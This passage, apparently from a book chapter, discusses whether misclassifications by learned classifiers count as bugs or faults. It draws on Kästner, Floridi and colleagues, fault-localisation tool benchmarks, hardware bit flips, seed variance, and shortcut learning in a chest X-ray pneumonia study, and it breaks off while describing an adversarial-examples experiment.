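Kästner recommends that engineers avoid the term "model bug". He made the case in a 2020 essay, *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering*, and develops it in a textbook, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025). He first asks what standard a program's output should be judged against. For a function that computes the date of the following day, the specification determines the right answer for every input. One wrong date is a bug, even if the developers decide not to fix it, and nobody would accept a function that got 99% of dates right. If the customer wanted the Hebrew calendar but the specification was written for the Gregorian calendar, a program that met the specification would be correct but useless. Verification checks a program against its specification, and validation checks it against the customer's needs. In these terms, the Patriot software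 that misclassified the Tornado may have passed verification and failed validation.

A program that detects cancer in medical scans has no specification of this kind. As with the truck, its developers have a general description of the task and a collection of examples, but no rules that determine the right answer for each input. According to Kästner, they expect some wrong predictions and would not reject a model over a single one. He thinks they should ask whether the model fits the problem, meaning whether its predictions are good enough for practical use despite the mistakes. Newton's laws are useful in this sense, since engineers rely on them even though they give wrong answers near the speed of light.

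The essay's title comes from a comparison between training a model and working out what a system should do. A training procedure infers rules that suit the data, much as a requirements engineer interviews users and infers a specification that suits them. The learned model then serves as the specification, and producing the code that runs it is usually straightforward. Asking whether the training data were representative is like asking whether the requirements engineer spoke to everyone concerned. Kästner admits one important difference, which is that people find most learned models hard to interpret and so hard to validate.

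The sensor example supports Kästner's conclusion, but for a different reason. He attributes the difficulty to the lack of a specification, and explicitly not to statistical noise, whereas noise causes all of the difficulty in the sensor example. A specification for the sensor is easy to write. If it requires the output "threat" for every reading above 0, the classifier is always correct. If it instead requires "threat" for every actual threat, the classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time, and no device with one sensor could meet the requirement. Whether 15.9% is acceptable depends on the use, as Kästner would say.

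The two arguments also apply to different cases. A sharp photograph of a civilian truck may contain hardly any noise, so the argument from overlapping readings does not cover it, but Kästner's argument does.

His argument seems weaker for single outputs than for models as a whole. A person can know that this vehicle was a truck and that the label was wrong without having a general rule for recognising trucks. Kästner accepts that examples can serve as partial specifications, and slides from his course, Carnegie Mellon University's *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, extend the idea. A voice assistant should understand "call mom" with very high accuracy, and a credit rating should not change with the applicant's gender. For the sensor, a higher reading should never turn "threat" into "non-threat". If a learned classifier gave "threat" for 0.5 and "non-threat" for 0.6, a tester would know something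 was wrong without knowing what either object was. The slides add that developers do not expect a model to always show every such capability, so these tests are still looser than the test of a date function.

### Definitions that keep the word "bug"

Many researchers have kept the word and adapted its definition. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) define a machine learning bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that makes the existing conditions differ from the required ones. Just before that definition, they use "bug" for the difference itself. The answer for the sensor depends on which sense is used.

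If the requirement allows up to 16% wrong labels, the classifier has no bug in either sense. If it allows only 10%, the classifier has a bug in one sense, because its existing behaviour differs from the required behaviour. In the other sense, a bug is an imperfection that causes this difference. Zhang and colleagues name three places where the imperfection may be: the data, the learning program, and the framework, which is the library of ready-made code that the program uses. The sensor's classifier has no imperfection in any of them. It fails the requirement because an error rate of 10% is not achievable with one sensor.

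*Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) lists the same three places but uses "fault" for the manifestation of a bug, such as the software operating incorrectly. Avižienis and colleagues use "fault" for the cause, so the truck's wrong label could be a fault in the 2022 paper's sense and the result of a fault in theirs.

*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) raises a more practical objection, arguing that the survey's definition should not be applied to learned models unchanged. Developers correct ordinary software by editing the source code, but they correct a model by retraining it on additional data, often the inputs that exposed the problem. When a model misclassifies one input, the same defect also tends to make it misclassify many similar inputs. The paper therefore redefines testing as a search for bugs that developers can use to improve the model.

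By this standard, looking for misclassified readings from the sensor is pointless, and retraining on them could do harm. Suppose a developer worried about missed threats takes a large training set and adds a second copy of every threat with a negative reading. The threshold that best fits the enlarged set is about −0.35. Misses would fall from 15.9% to 8.9%, but false alarms would rise to 25.7%, and the overall error rate would rise from 15.9% to 17.3%. The developer might want this result if misses did more harm than false alarms, but it would then be better to calculate the threshold from the relative harm of the two errors.

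Some AI developers use "bug" more freely. DeepMind (2019), Google's AI laboratory, described three approaches to finding and eliminating bugs in "learned predictive models". It argued that testing on held-out data reveals only average performance, while users also need acceptable performance in the worst case. Users can reasonably expect this of a network whose classes are clearly distinct. The one-sensor classifier cannot achieve it, because any threat, however dangerous, may produce a low reading.

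### Whether software can malfunction at all

Philosophers have asked more generally what it means for an artifact to malfunction. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two ways. An artifact dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective at its job than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It misfunctions if it can do its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect, like an oven that cooks well but scorches the floor. A car's exhaust fumes do not count as a misfunction while all comparable cars pollute, but they could if clean cars became widely available at a similar cost.

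Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot dysfunction. Judging that something dysfunctions means comparing it with others of its type. Every copy of a program follows the same design, so no copy can be worse than the rest unless the hardware is to blame. If a programmer meant to multiply two numbers but wrote an instruction to add them, every copy will reliably add them, because the error is in the design, for which the designer is responsible. They allow that software can misfunction in a limited sense, when a whole design has a side effect that a comparable design lacks, such as a word processor that restarts whenever the user takes a certain series of steps, although a competing product does not.

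On this account, the sensor's classifier does not dysfunction, since every copy gives the same label for a reading of −0.5. A missed threat need not be any other kind of malfunction either, because according to the paper a well-functioning anti-aircraft missile may miss its target. It is less clear whether the classifier misfunctions. A wrong label is not really a side effect of classifying in the way that a scorched floor is a side effect of cooking. If we set that aside and ask only whether the harm is avoidable, the answer depends on the price and availability of the second sensor. If that sensor is expensive or unavailable, the misclassifications resemble exhaust fumes before clean cars existed. If it becomes cheap, the one-sensor system starts to misfunction, even though its software has not changed.

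Floridi and colleagues trace what people call software malfunctions to design errors or hardware failures, and the sensor example contains neither. They could answer that it contains no malfunction either, and the missile example suggests they would. That answer is consistent, but then a safety engineer cannot tell whether software is dangerous just by deciding whether it has malfunctioned.

In their reply, *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reject two assumptions behind the argument. The first is that engineers completely control a machine's behaviour through the software they write, but software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The second is that software is self-contained, but many people and other programs affect how it is made and run. They conclude that digital products can perform badly without any hardware failure or design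 error. In a short summary of the paper, de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it.

Both sides discuss an update to the online game EVE Online. Thorsteinsson (2007), head of the game's software group, explained in *About the boot.ini issue* that a graphics upgrade released that December had deleted a Windows startup file called boot.ini, and that some players' computers would not start afterwards. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to the game's designers, who had given one of their own files the same name. Buda and colleagues say the reply puts some of the blame on Microsoft's engineers for not making Windows refuse the deletion, and object that this only moves responsibility from one group of software engineers to another.

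The sensor example supports the reply's conclusion but not its reasons. The classifier compares a reading with one number, so it is simple enough to understand. The engineer has complete control over it, and it depends on no one else's code. It still gives undesirable results without a hardware failure or a design error. Its missed threats are also easy to explain, because threats and non-threats sometimes produce the same readings. A large neural network may also be hard to understand, but that is a separate problem from misclassification.

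Buda and colleagues, who include Primiero, one of the three philosophers who made the original argument, extend the theory to systems that learn from data. They treat the training data, the training procedure and the learned model as parts of one system. Mistakes and omissions in the data or the procedure are errors of design. The learned model has no functional specification of its own because its function emerges from training. It can have two other kinds of error. An error of prediction is any mismatch between the predicted label and the true one. An error of justification occurs when the model relies on something it should not, even if the predicted label is right.

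In this taxonomy, the sensor's misclassifications are prediction errors without design errors. Buda and colleagues call prediction errors inevitable and give several reasons, including the irreducible error. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all classification algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible datasets. That reason is weaker, since a developer needs a classifier for only one task. If threats always read above 0 and non-threats always below, a threshold of 0 would never be wrong, and the theorem would still hold.

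When a threat has a reading of −0.5, a classifier that outputs "non-threat" makes an error of prediction. A classifier that outputs "threat" gives the right label but makes an error of justification, because the reading does not support that label. The paper describes a similar pair of outcomes for a face recognition system and a man with feminine features. Such cases may have no error-free output, which is a good reason not to treat every error in the taxonomy as something to correct.

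They also consider judging a system by the distance between the distribution of its outputs and a correct reference distribution. For the sensor, the simplest such test would compare the share of objects labelled "threat" with the true share, which is 50%. With a threshold of 0, misses and false alarms are equally common, so the share is exactly 50% and the classifier passes, even though 15.9% of its labels are wrong. With a threshold of −1.15, the share is about 77%, so the classifier does worse on the test, even though it better serves a designer who fears misses. A test that compared each label with the truth would detect the wrong labels at threshold 0, but it would still favour that threshold over −1.15 unless it also took account of how bad each kind of error is.

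### Which misclassifications are unavoidable

So far we have assumed that the threshold is in the best place. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on poor data and ends up with a threshold of 0.5. Its error rate is 18.8%, of which 15.9 percentage points are irreducible and 2.9 are not. The best classifier would also miss a threat with a reading of −0.4, so missing it is no evidence against this one. But the best classifier would catch a threat with a reading of 0.3, so missing that threat is evidence against this one. In the sensor example, we can tell the two kinds of miss apart because we know both curves.

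Nobody knows the corresponding curves for photographs of vehicles. Buda and colleagues note that the irreducible error assumes knowledge of the true probability distribution. Developers have only a sample of images, so they can measure a network's error rate but can seldom show how much of it is irreducible. A developer who says that "some errors are unavoidable" is probably right about the network, but hasn't shown that the truck's wrong label is one of those errors. The label might also come from a coding mistake in the training program, which the measured error rate alone would not reveal.

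It is easier to show that a misclassification was avoidable. If people, or another network, can reliably label the same images correctly, then the images contain enough information and the irreducible error must be low. Buda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network that normally performed well confidently labelled it a gibbon. Buda and colleagues discuss this alongside the irreducible error, under errors of prediction, but people still see a panda in the altered picture, so noise in the picture cannot explain the mistake.

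Patterns among the misclassifications provide further evidence. With one sensor, every threat has the same 15.9% chance of being missed, and if the sensor's deviations vary from moment to moment, a second reading may well correct the first. Kästner points out that learned models usually make systematic mistakes. A cancer detector might miss every case of a rare cancer with little effect on its overall accuracy. He recommends measuring accuracy separately for important groups of inputs. If the drone's network misclassified nearly all trucks of one model, chance would be a poor explanation. The pattern would not prove that retraining could help, though, because those trucks might look identical to a military vehicle from the air.

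A network could also reach the irreducible error and still be unfit for its purpose, which carmakers would call a functional insufficiency. For the truck, the investigator could start by showing the image to people who do not know what the vehicle was. If they see only a blur and do no better than the network, a better camera or a second source of information is more likely to help than retraining. If they all recognize a civilian truck, the investigator should look for the cause in the network and its training.

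## Faults in the training program, hardware faults and chance differences between networks

Developers make mistakes in the program that trains a network, as they do in any other program. If one of those mistakes led the drone's network to mislabel the truck, the investigator has a traditional software fault, with a line of code to correct. Developers find such faults, but these faults are often harder to find than the error in the Patriot's clock. Because training involves chance, it can also be hard to tell which wrong labels a given fault caused.

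### The faults that developers report

To learn what goes wrong in practice, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, read 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites where programmers share code and ask for help. All of them concerned projects using TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three popular libraries for building neural networks. Only 149 described a fault specific to neural networks. Interviews with 20 developers, half of them academics, produced another 226 reports. The researchers sorted all 375 into 92 types under five headings:

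- Model: an unsuitable structure, such as too many layers
- Tensors and inputs: data in the wrong shape or format
- Training: problems with the training data, its preparation, the loss function or the settings
- GPU usage: misuse of the graphics processors that do the arithmetic
- API: wrong calls to the library

Training is the largest group, and the interviews contributed four times as many reports to it as the websites did. A shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews but in none of the website items, probably because strangers on a website cannot help with it. In a survey of 21 other developers, at least half had met 13 of the 15 categories they were asked about. Nearly all (95%) had experienced problems with training data, and most of those said these problems took a lot of effort to fix.

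Humbatova and colleagues use "fault" broadly, counting a layer as wrong if changing it remedied the network's low accuracy. One interviewee halved the number of layers and got better results, although no requirement specified the number. This usage fits the definition of a fault as an "adjudged" cause, but it puts a poor guess in the same category as a coding mistake.

None of the 92 types is a change to the weights after training. The developers traced their problems to code, settings or data, which supports the view that naming the weights as the cause explains little. However, engineers can sometimes correct a network by changing its weights, as they did with a collision-avoidance network.

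### From a line of code to a wrong label

In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues inserted bugs into a program that learns to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and into the libraries it uses. One bug changed a value called label smoothing from 0 to 1 in the function that calculates the loss.

Label smoothing is a legitimate technique that discourages a network from becoming too confident. For a question with two answers, the recorded class *y* is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. Smoothing by an amount *s* replaces it with the target

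*t* = *y*(1 − *s*) + *s*/2

The target is the recorded class when *s* = 0 and one half for every review when *s* = 1, so at *s* = 1 the network gets no information about which reviews are positive.

Suppose the network gives a positive review a share *p* of 0.9 for "positive". The slope of the loss with respect to the network's score is *p* − *t*. In the correct program this is −0.1, so the next training step raises the score slightly. In the altered program it is +0.4, so the step lowers a score that was right. Training would keep pushing *p* towards 0.5 for every review, where the label is no better than chance. Jia and colleagues found that the change significantly reduced accuracy. Restoring the zero and retraining the network would remove the cause.

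A real mistake with a loss function was harder to notice. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) reproduces a script that a developer posted on Stack Overflow because it performed badly and she could not find out why. Its last layer used softmax, which makes the probabilities of the classes sum to 1, but its loss was `binary_crossentropy`, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The script also specified "accuracy" as a metric. Keras at the time matched that metric to the loss, so it reported the share of yes-or-no questions answered correctly.

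If there are 20 classes and an untrained network gives each of them 5%, its output counts as a "no" for every class, and 19 of those 20 answers are correct. Keras would report an accuracy of 95%, although the network picks the right class only one time in 20. A developer who trusted that figure might deploy a network that gets most of its labels wrong. Replacing `binary` with `categorical` corrects the fault and gives the loss described earlier for the truck.

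Many faults produce no warning. Jia and colleagues created 1,832 faulty versions of the film-review program and its libraries. About 60% ran to the end without a visible error, and nearly all the rest crashed. The median accuracy of those that finished was close to that of the correct program. Some bugs had no effect on the result, for instance because both branches of a condition did the same thing. Others may have had small effects that were hidden by random variation in training, since the researchers trained each faulty version only once.

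### How well tools locate such faults

Several tools examine a training script, or monitor it as it runs, to identify the likely fault. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the first independent comparison of four of them. DeepFD trains the network 20 times and compares these runs with those of networks known to be faulty. NeuraLint checks the script against 23 rules without training the network. UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis monitor a training run for suspicious values, and UMLAUT also checks the network's structure.

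The benchmark had 22 faulty programs, nine with real faults and 13 with inserted ones. The researchers first counted how many of the known faults each tool identified. They then searched for other changes that would repair each program equally well, and counted those as correct answers too.

| Tool | Known faults found | Found when equivalent repairs count | Average running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
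| DeepFD | 31% | 61% | 278 |
| NeuraLint | 22% | 39% | 9 |
| UMLAUT | 21% | 25% | 41 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 15% | 20% | 14 |

The tools' results were stable over 20 runs, so their misses were not due to chance. They also raised false alarms: even when equivalent repairs counted as correct, on average only 41% of the faults that DeepFD named were right. NeuraLint's makers had reported that it found 71% of the faults in their own collection, a far larger share than it found here.

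The search for other repairs is more relevant to the truck than the hit rates are. It changed one setting at a time, trained each new version ten times, and kept those whose average accuracy matched or beat that of the known repair. It found 291 alternatives for one program that classified handwritten digits, where the inserted fault was an unsuitable activation function (the simple rule applied to each sum in a layer). On average, it found 69 alternatives per inserted fault and 28 per real one.

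If 291 different changes would repair a program, it is hard to say that the fault is in one particular place. The Patriot clock could also have been repaired in more than one way, but an engineer could see from the code why each repair would work. The 291 alternatives all restore average accuracy but have nothing else in common, and two of them might still label a particular image differently. Having so many alternatives also makes the tools look better than they are, since each tool was scored against the alternative that gave it the best result.

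Morovati and colleagues built a tool, FL4Deep, which also examines the data and the computer the network will run on. They tested it on 100 faulty scripts. Twenty came from Stack Overflow, and the other 80 were variants of these with inserted faults. Some scripts had more than one fault.

| Type of fault | Number | Found by FL4Deep | Found by the best of four older tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 19 | 16 | 8 |
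| Different library versions in training and use | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Loss function | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Too little training | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| Optimiser (the rule for changing the weights) | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Activation function | 26 | 24 | 26 |

FL4Deep found 82 of the 106 faults, but its makers ran this test themselves and had written specific rules for mismatched libraries. UMLAUT's perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a tool that gives the same warning for nearly every program will seldom miss that fault. In the independent comparison, UMLAUT recommended a softmax activation in the last layer for 20 of the 22 programs, and in 73% of those cases the layer already had one.

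### Whether inserted faults resemble real ones

Most of the faults in both tests were inserted, because real ones are hard to reproduce. An earlier team checked 58 real faults collected for DeepFD and could reliably reproduce only nine, which became the real faults in the independent benchmark. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) kept 25 of the same 58 in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, so researchers disagree about which faults are usable.

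Ahmed and colleagues tested whether inserted faults have the same effects as real ones. For each of 86 real faults with known corrections, they trained five networks from the faulty version and five from the corrected version. They then inserted other faults into the corrected version and obtained more networks from the results. For each test image, they counted the pairs, out of five, in which the corrected network was right and the faulty one was wrong.

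Suppose an inserted fault spoils one image in all five pairs and a second image in two, while the real fault spoils the first image in three pairs and the second in four. The shares are 1.0 and 0.4 for the inserted fault and 0.6 and 0.8 for the real one. To measure similarity, the researchers added up the smaller share for each image and divided by the sum of the larger shares. This gives (0.6 + 0.4)/(1.0 + 0.8), or about 0.56. Two faults with identical effects would score 1.

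Faults inserted into the code or data before training resembled real faults more closely than changes made to a network after training. They had the highest median similarity for 64 of the 86 real faults, and two ways of altering a trained network had the highest for the other 22. Even so, the typical similarity for faults inserted before training was only about 0.15 to 0.25, depending on the kind of change. An inserted fault may lower accuracy about as much as a real one but cause the network to misclassify mostly different images.

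A tool's hit rate on inserted faults may therefore be a poor guide to its hit rate on real ones. In the comparison by Humbatova and colleagues, NeuraLint found 50% of the inserted faults but 22% of the real ones when equivalent repairs counted. For DeepFD the figures were 68% and 50%. If an investigator runs one of these tools on the drone's training program and gets no warning, that is fairly weak evidence that the program has no fault.

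### A flipped bit in the hardware

A network with good weights from a correct training program can still produce a wrong label if the hardware malfunctions. High-energy particles sometimes strike a chip and flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Computers often store each of a network's numbers in 32 bits. If one of those numbers is 0.5, flipping its least significant bit changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the most significant bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A number that large can overwhelm the rest of the calculation.

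Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, simulated hardware faults in 30 networks. For each fault, they flipped one random bit in the output of one layer while the network classified an image. Between 96% and 99% of the flips left the label unchanged.

The researchers also asked which wrong labels would be dangerous in a self-driving car. Mistaking a bus for a cab is probably harmless, since the car would brake for either, but mistaking it for an albatross might not be. They tested this on two collections of everyday images, ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

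| Image collection | Dangerous share of ordinary misclassifications | Dangerous share of label changes caused by a flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Under 10% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | About 20% | 37% |

Laskar and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a network usually confuses similar things, such as a cat and a dog, while a flipped bit can change the result to anything. They conclude that networks in safety-critical systems probably need protection against hardware faults.

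However, these percentages are shares of the wrong labels, and flipped bits cause few of those. The ImageNet networks misclassified about 25% of images without any hardware fault. If about 6% of those misclassifications were dangerous, as the paper's ratio of 4.1 between the two shares implies, the networks produced about 1.6 dangerous labels per 100 images. A flip changed the label about 2% of the time, and 26% of those changes were dangerous. Even if a flip occurred during every classification, flips would cause about 0.5 dangerous labels per 100 images, and real flips are far rarer. Protecting the hardware would prevent some especially bizarre labels but leave most of the dangerous ones.

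A flipped bit is the easiest fault for the investigator in the truck case to confirm or rule out. If the drone stored the image, the investigator can run it through a fresh copy of the network on another computer. A different label would point to a hardware fault, while the same wrong label would mean that the weights produce the error even without a damaged bit.

### Networks that differ only by chance

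Suppose the investigator finds no bug or hardware fault, then retrains the network with the same code and pictures, and the new network labels the truck correctly.

Networks can differ by chance because training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the pictures. A number called the seed determines which random numbers the computer generates. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their seeds for *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The networks performed almost equally well on the standard test but differed on stress tests, which present harder or less familiar inputs. One stress test for image classifiers used pixelated photographs, and one for networks that detect eye disease used pictures from a type of camera not used for the training data.

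Networks from identical training runs sometimes differ even on the standard test. Jia and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pham and colleagues found accuracy differences of around 10% between such runs. Fixing the random seed does not always remove the variation, because some operations on graphics processors can give slightly different results each time.

The seed is arguably a fault. If the engineers had used another seed, the network would have labelled the truck correctly, and engineers can change the seed. Under the definition of a fault given by Avižienis and colleagues, someone could adjudge the seed to be the cause.

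But a correction should do more than fix the one case that prompted it. If two networks trained with different seeds each misclassify 200 of 10,000 test images, with 120 of those in common, replacing the first network with the second would correct 80 errors and introduce 80 new ones. Seed 41 is not inherently worse than seed 42 for recognising trucks, and after any change to the code or the training images, the same seed would produce a different network with different mistakes. An engineer could not have known in advance that the seed was a bad one, and would learn nothing from this case about how to choose the next.

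The requirement is a better candidate for the fault. If ten networks all pass the acceptance test and three of them mislabel civilian trucks seen from above, the test was too weak to separate the good networks from the bad. Adding pictures of such trucks to the test would let the engineers reject those three, whatever their seeds. Adding them to the training data might improve all ten. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training process and its standard test don't determine which of many networks with equally good test results the engineers will get.

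The second network's correct label does not prove that the first network's mistake was avoidable. In the one-sensor example, a lower threshold caught more threats but raised more false alarms. The second network may similarly label more vehicles of every kind as civilian. The investigator would have to compare the networks on many pictures of both trucks and military vehicles before concluding that one tells them apart better.

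### A test for the training program

Two networks from the same program can differ by chance, so comparing one network from a suspect program with one from a corrected program shows little. A fairer test, suggested by the research, is to call a training program faulty if the networks it produces are reliably worse than those from the corrected version. For their comparisons, Ahmed and colleagues trained five networks per version, and Humbatova and colleagues trained ten.

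Those numbers are enough to detect a serious bug but not a subtle one. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a bug lowers it by half a point. With five networks from each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.63 points, which is larger than the bug's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bug at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer would need about 63 networks from each version. Training that many is practical if each takes a minute, but not if each takes a week on expensive hardware.

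The engineer must also decide what "worse" means. In *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software*, Nakajima (2019) trained one network to read handwritten digits with a program thought to be correct and another with a copy that contained a deliberate bug. Both networks were more than 95% accurate on the standard test, with indistinguishable results. Nakajima then used each network to distort the training images slightly and retrained each program on its own distorted set. Accuracy on the ordinary test images fell by about 10 percentage points for the correct program and about 40 for the faulty one. Part of this gap may come from the images, because the two sets were not equally distorted. Still, the standard test alone would not have revealed the bug. For the drone, comparing overall accuracy could miss a bug that mainly affects civilian trucks.

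A program can also pass the test while containing a mistake that has no effect under the current settings. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a dormant fault, and it could take effect as soon as someone changes a setting.

The word "corrected" causes a different problem. If a larger network or twice as many pictures gives better results, the original program would be faulty under the test merely because someone improved it. To avoid this, the engineer needs a reason other than the better results to call the new version a correction. A program that pairs pictures with the wrong classes does something its author never intended, so repairing it is a correction. But few authors intend a particular number of layers, beyond wanting the network to work, and many of the faults in the taxonomy involve choices like this.

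Even a clear test result about the program can't establish what caused one particular label. Suppose that nine of ten networks from the faulty program mislabel the truck, and two of ten from the corrected program do. The investigator could justifiably record that the bug made this misclassification much more likely. But the investigator could not record that the drone's network would have labelled the truck correctly without the bug, since some networks from the corrected program also mislabel it.

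## Misclassifications that come from patterns in the training data

A network can lower its training loss by using any pattern that helps predict the recorded class, even one unrelated to what the engineers want it to recognise. If nearly all the military vehicles in the drone's training pictures stood on dirt roads, the network could reach a low loss by relying on the road. It would do well on test pictures from the same collection but might mislabel a civilian truck on a dirt road. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It can happen without any mistake in the training program, and networks that differ only in their random seeds may all learn the same shortcut.

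### A pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on new patients from those two hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

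The score in the table is the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect network would score 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
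| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between scores on X-rays from the training hospitals and scores on X-rays from elsewhere. In three of them, the networks did significantly worse on the outside X-rays. The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, from 0.931 on X-rays from those hospitals to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

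The score of 0.931 is strange, since the same network scored only 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients. This happened because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. So if we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the pooled test, there is a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. If a rule ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, it would get all of these pairs right. It would tie on the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital. Ties count as half, so it would score about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule and got 0.861.

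So knowing which hospital an X-ray came from was enough to get most of the pooled score. Within each hospital, the network trained on both did about as well as the one trained on that hospital alone. Its score in Indiana was also no worse than its scores within the two training hospitals, which suggests that the pooled score of 0.931 was the misleading one. When the researchers set the threshold to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test, but 77% both at NIH and in Indiana.

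### How the researchers found the hospital signal

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. This shows that the images contain information about which hospital they came from, but it doesn't show that the pneumonia networks used that information.

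A second experiment is better evidence of that. The researchers made five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score on new patients from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
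| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia in the training data, the networks no longer did better on those patients than on patients from Indiana. The networks trained on unequal rates also scored lower on the Indiana patients, which suggests they became worse at recognising pneumonia itself, but the margins of error overlap.

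Part of the signal was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have removed the whole signal. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images make this possible.

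Training on images from one hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network identified without error whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of patients against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images manually.

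### Whether the data, the choice of data or the claim was at fault

The case for blaming the data is fairly weak. The X-rays were genuine, and the hospitals treated different patients. Many at Mount Sinai were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while everyone in the Indiana set was an outpatient. The labels were less uniform, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. A common standard would probably narrow the gap between the hospitals, but the difference in patients would remain.

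Blaming the choice of data is more convincing. Someone decided to pool data from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, and the experiment with equal rates shows that a different choice removes the false advantage. However, a developer looking only at the pooled test would see the score fall from 0.899 to 0.739 and might conclude that the correction had made the network worse.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes how, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, developers used chest scans of children as the healthy comparison for scans of Covid-19 patients, and their networks learned to tell adults from children. This could have happened even if every scan was labelled correctly. Giunchiglia and colleagues think developers should write down requirements before they collect any data, because many unwanted behaviours violate a requirement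 that someone could have stated in advance. It would have been easy to require that the score not depend on the patient's age, but a similar requirement for the make of scanner is harder to write because somebody first has to notice that the scanners differ.

The third candidate is the claim made for the network. A doctor ranking a mixed list of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai could sensibly take the hospital into account, and 0.931 would be a fair score for that task. The number becomes misleading when someone presents it as a measure of how well the network detects pneumonia in an X-ray. Knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor decide which of two Mount Sinai patients to treat first.

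Testing at other hospitals is the usual check on such claims, but it can't catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube. It might work in every hospital that uses such tubes but miss untreated patients. Only a statement of what the network is for would reveal the problem.

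Of the three, the choice of data is the most useful to record, because an engineer can change it and we have evidence that the change works. But it counts as a fault only in relation to the claim. For the drone, the investigator could compare the error rates for civilian trucks on dirt roads and the same truck models on asphalt. If the rate is much higher on dirt roads, the network has probably learned to use the road to classify the truck, and adding more pictures of civilian trucks on dirt roads would be an obvious correction to try.

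### Patterns that people cannot see

A person could spot a dirt road or a metal token by looking at the right images, but networks also use patterns that nobody can see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial examples, which are imperceptibly altered images like the panda that a network labelled a gibbon. Many researchers had regarded such mistakes as flaws in the network that better training would remove.

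Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network only on images that looked mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a new class. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs might become cats, for example.
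3. They altered the photograph very slightly, until the first network gave it the new class.
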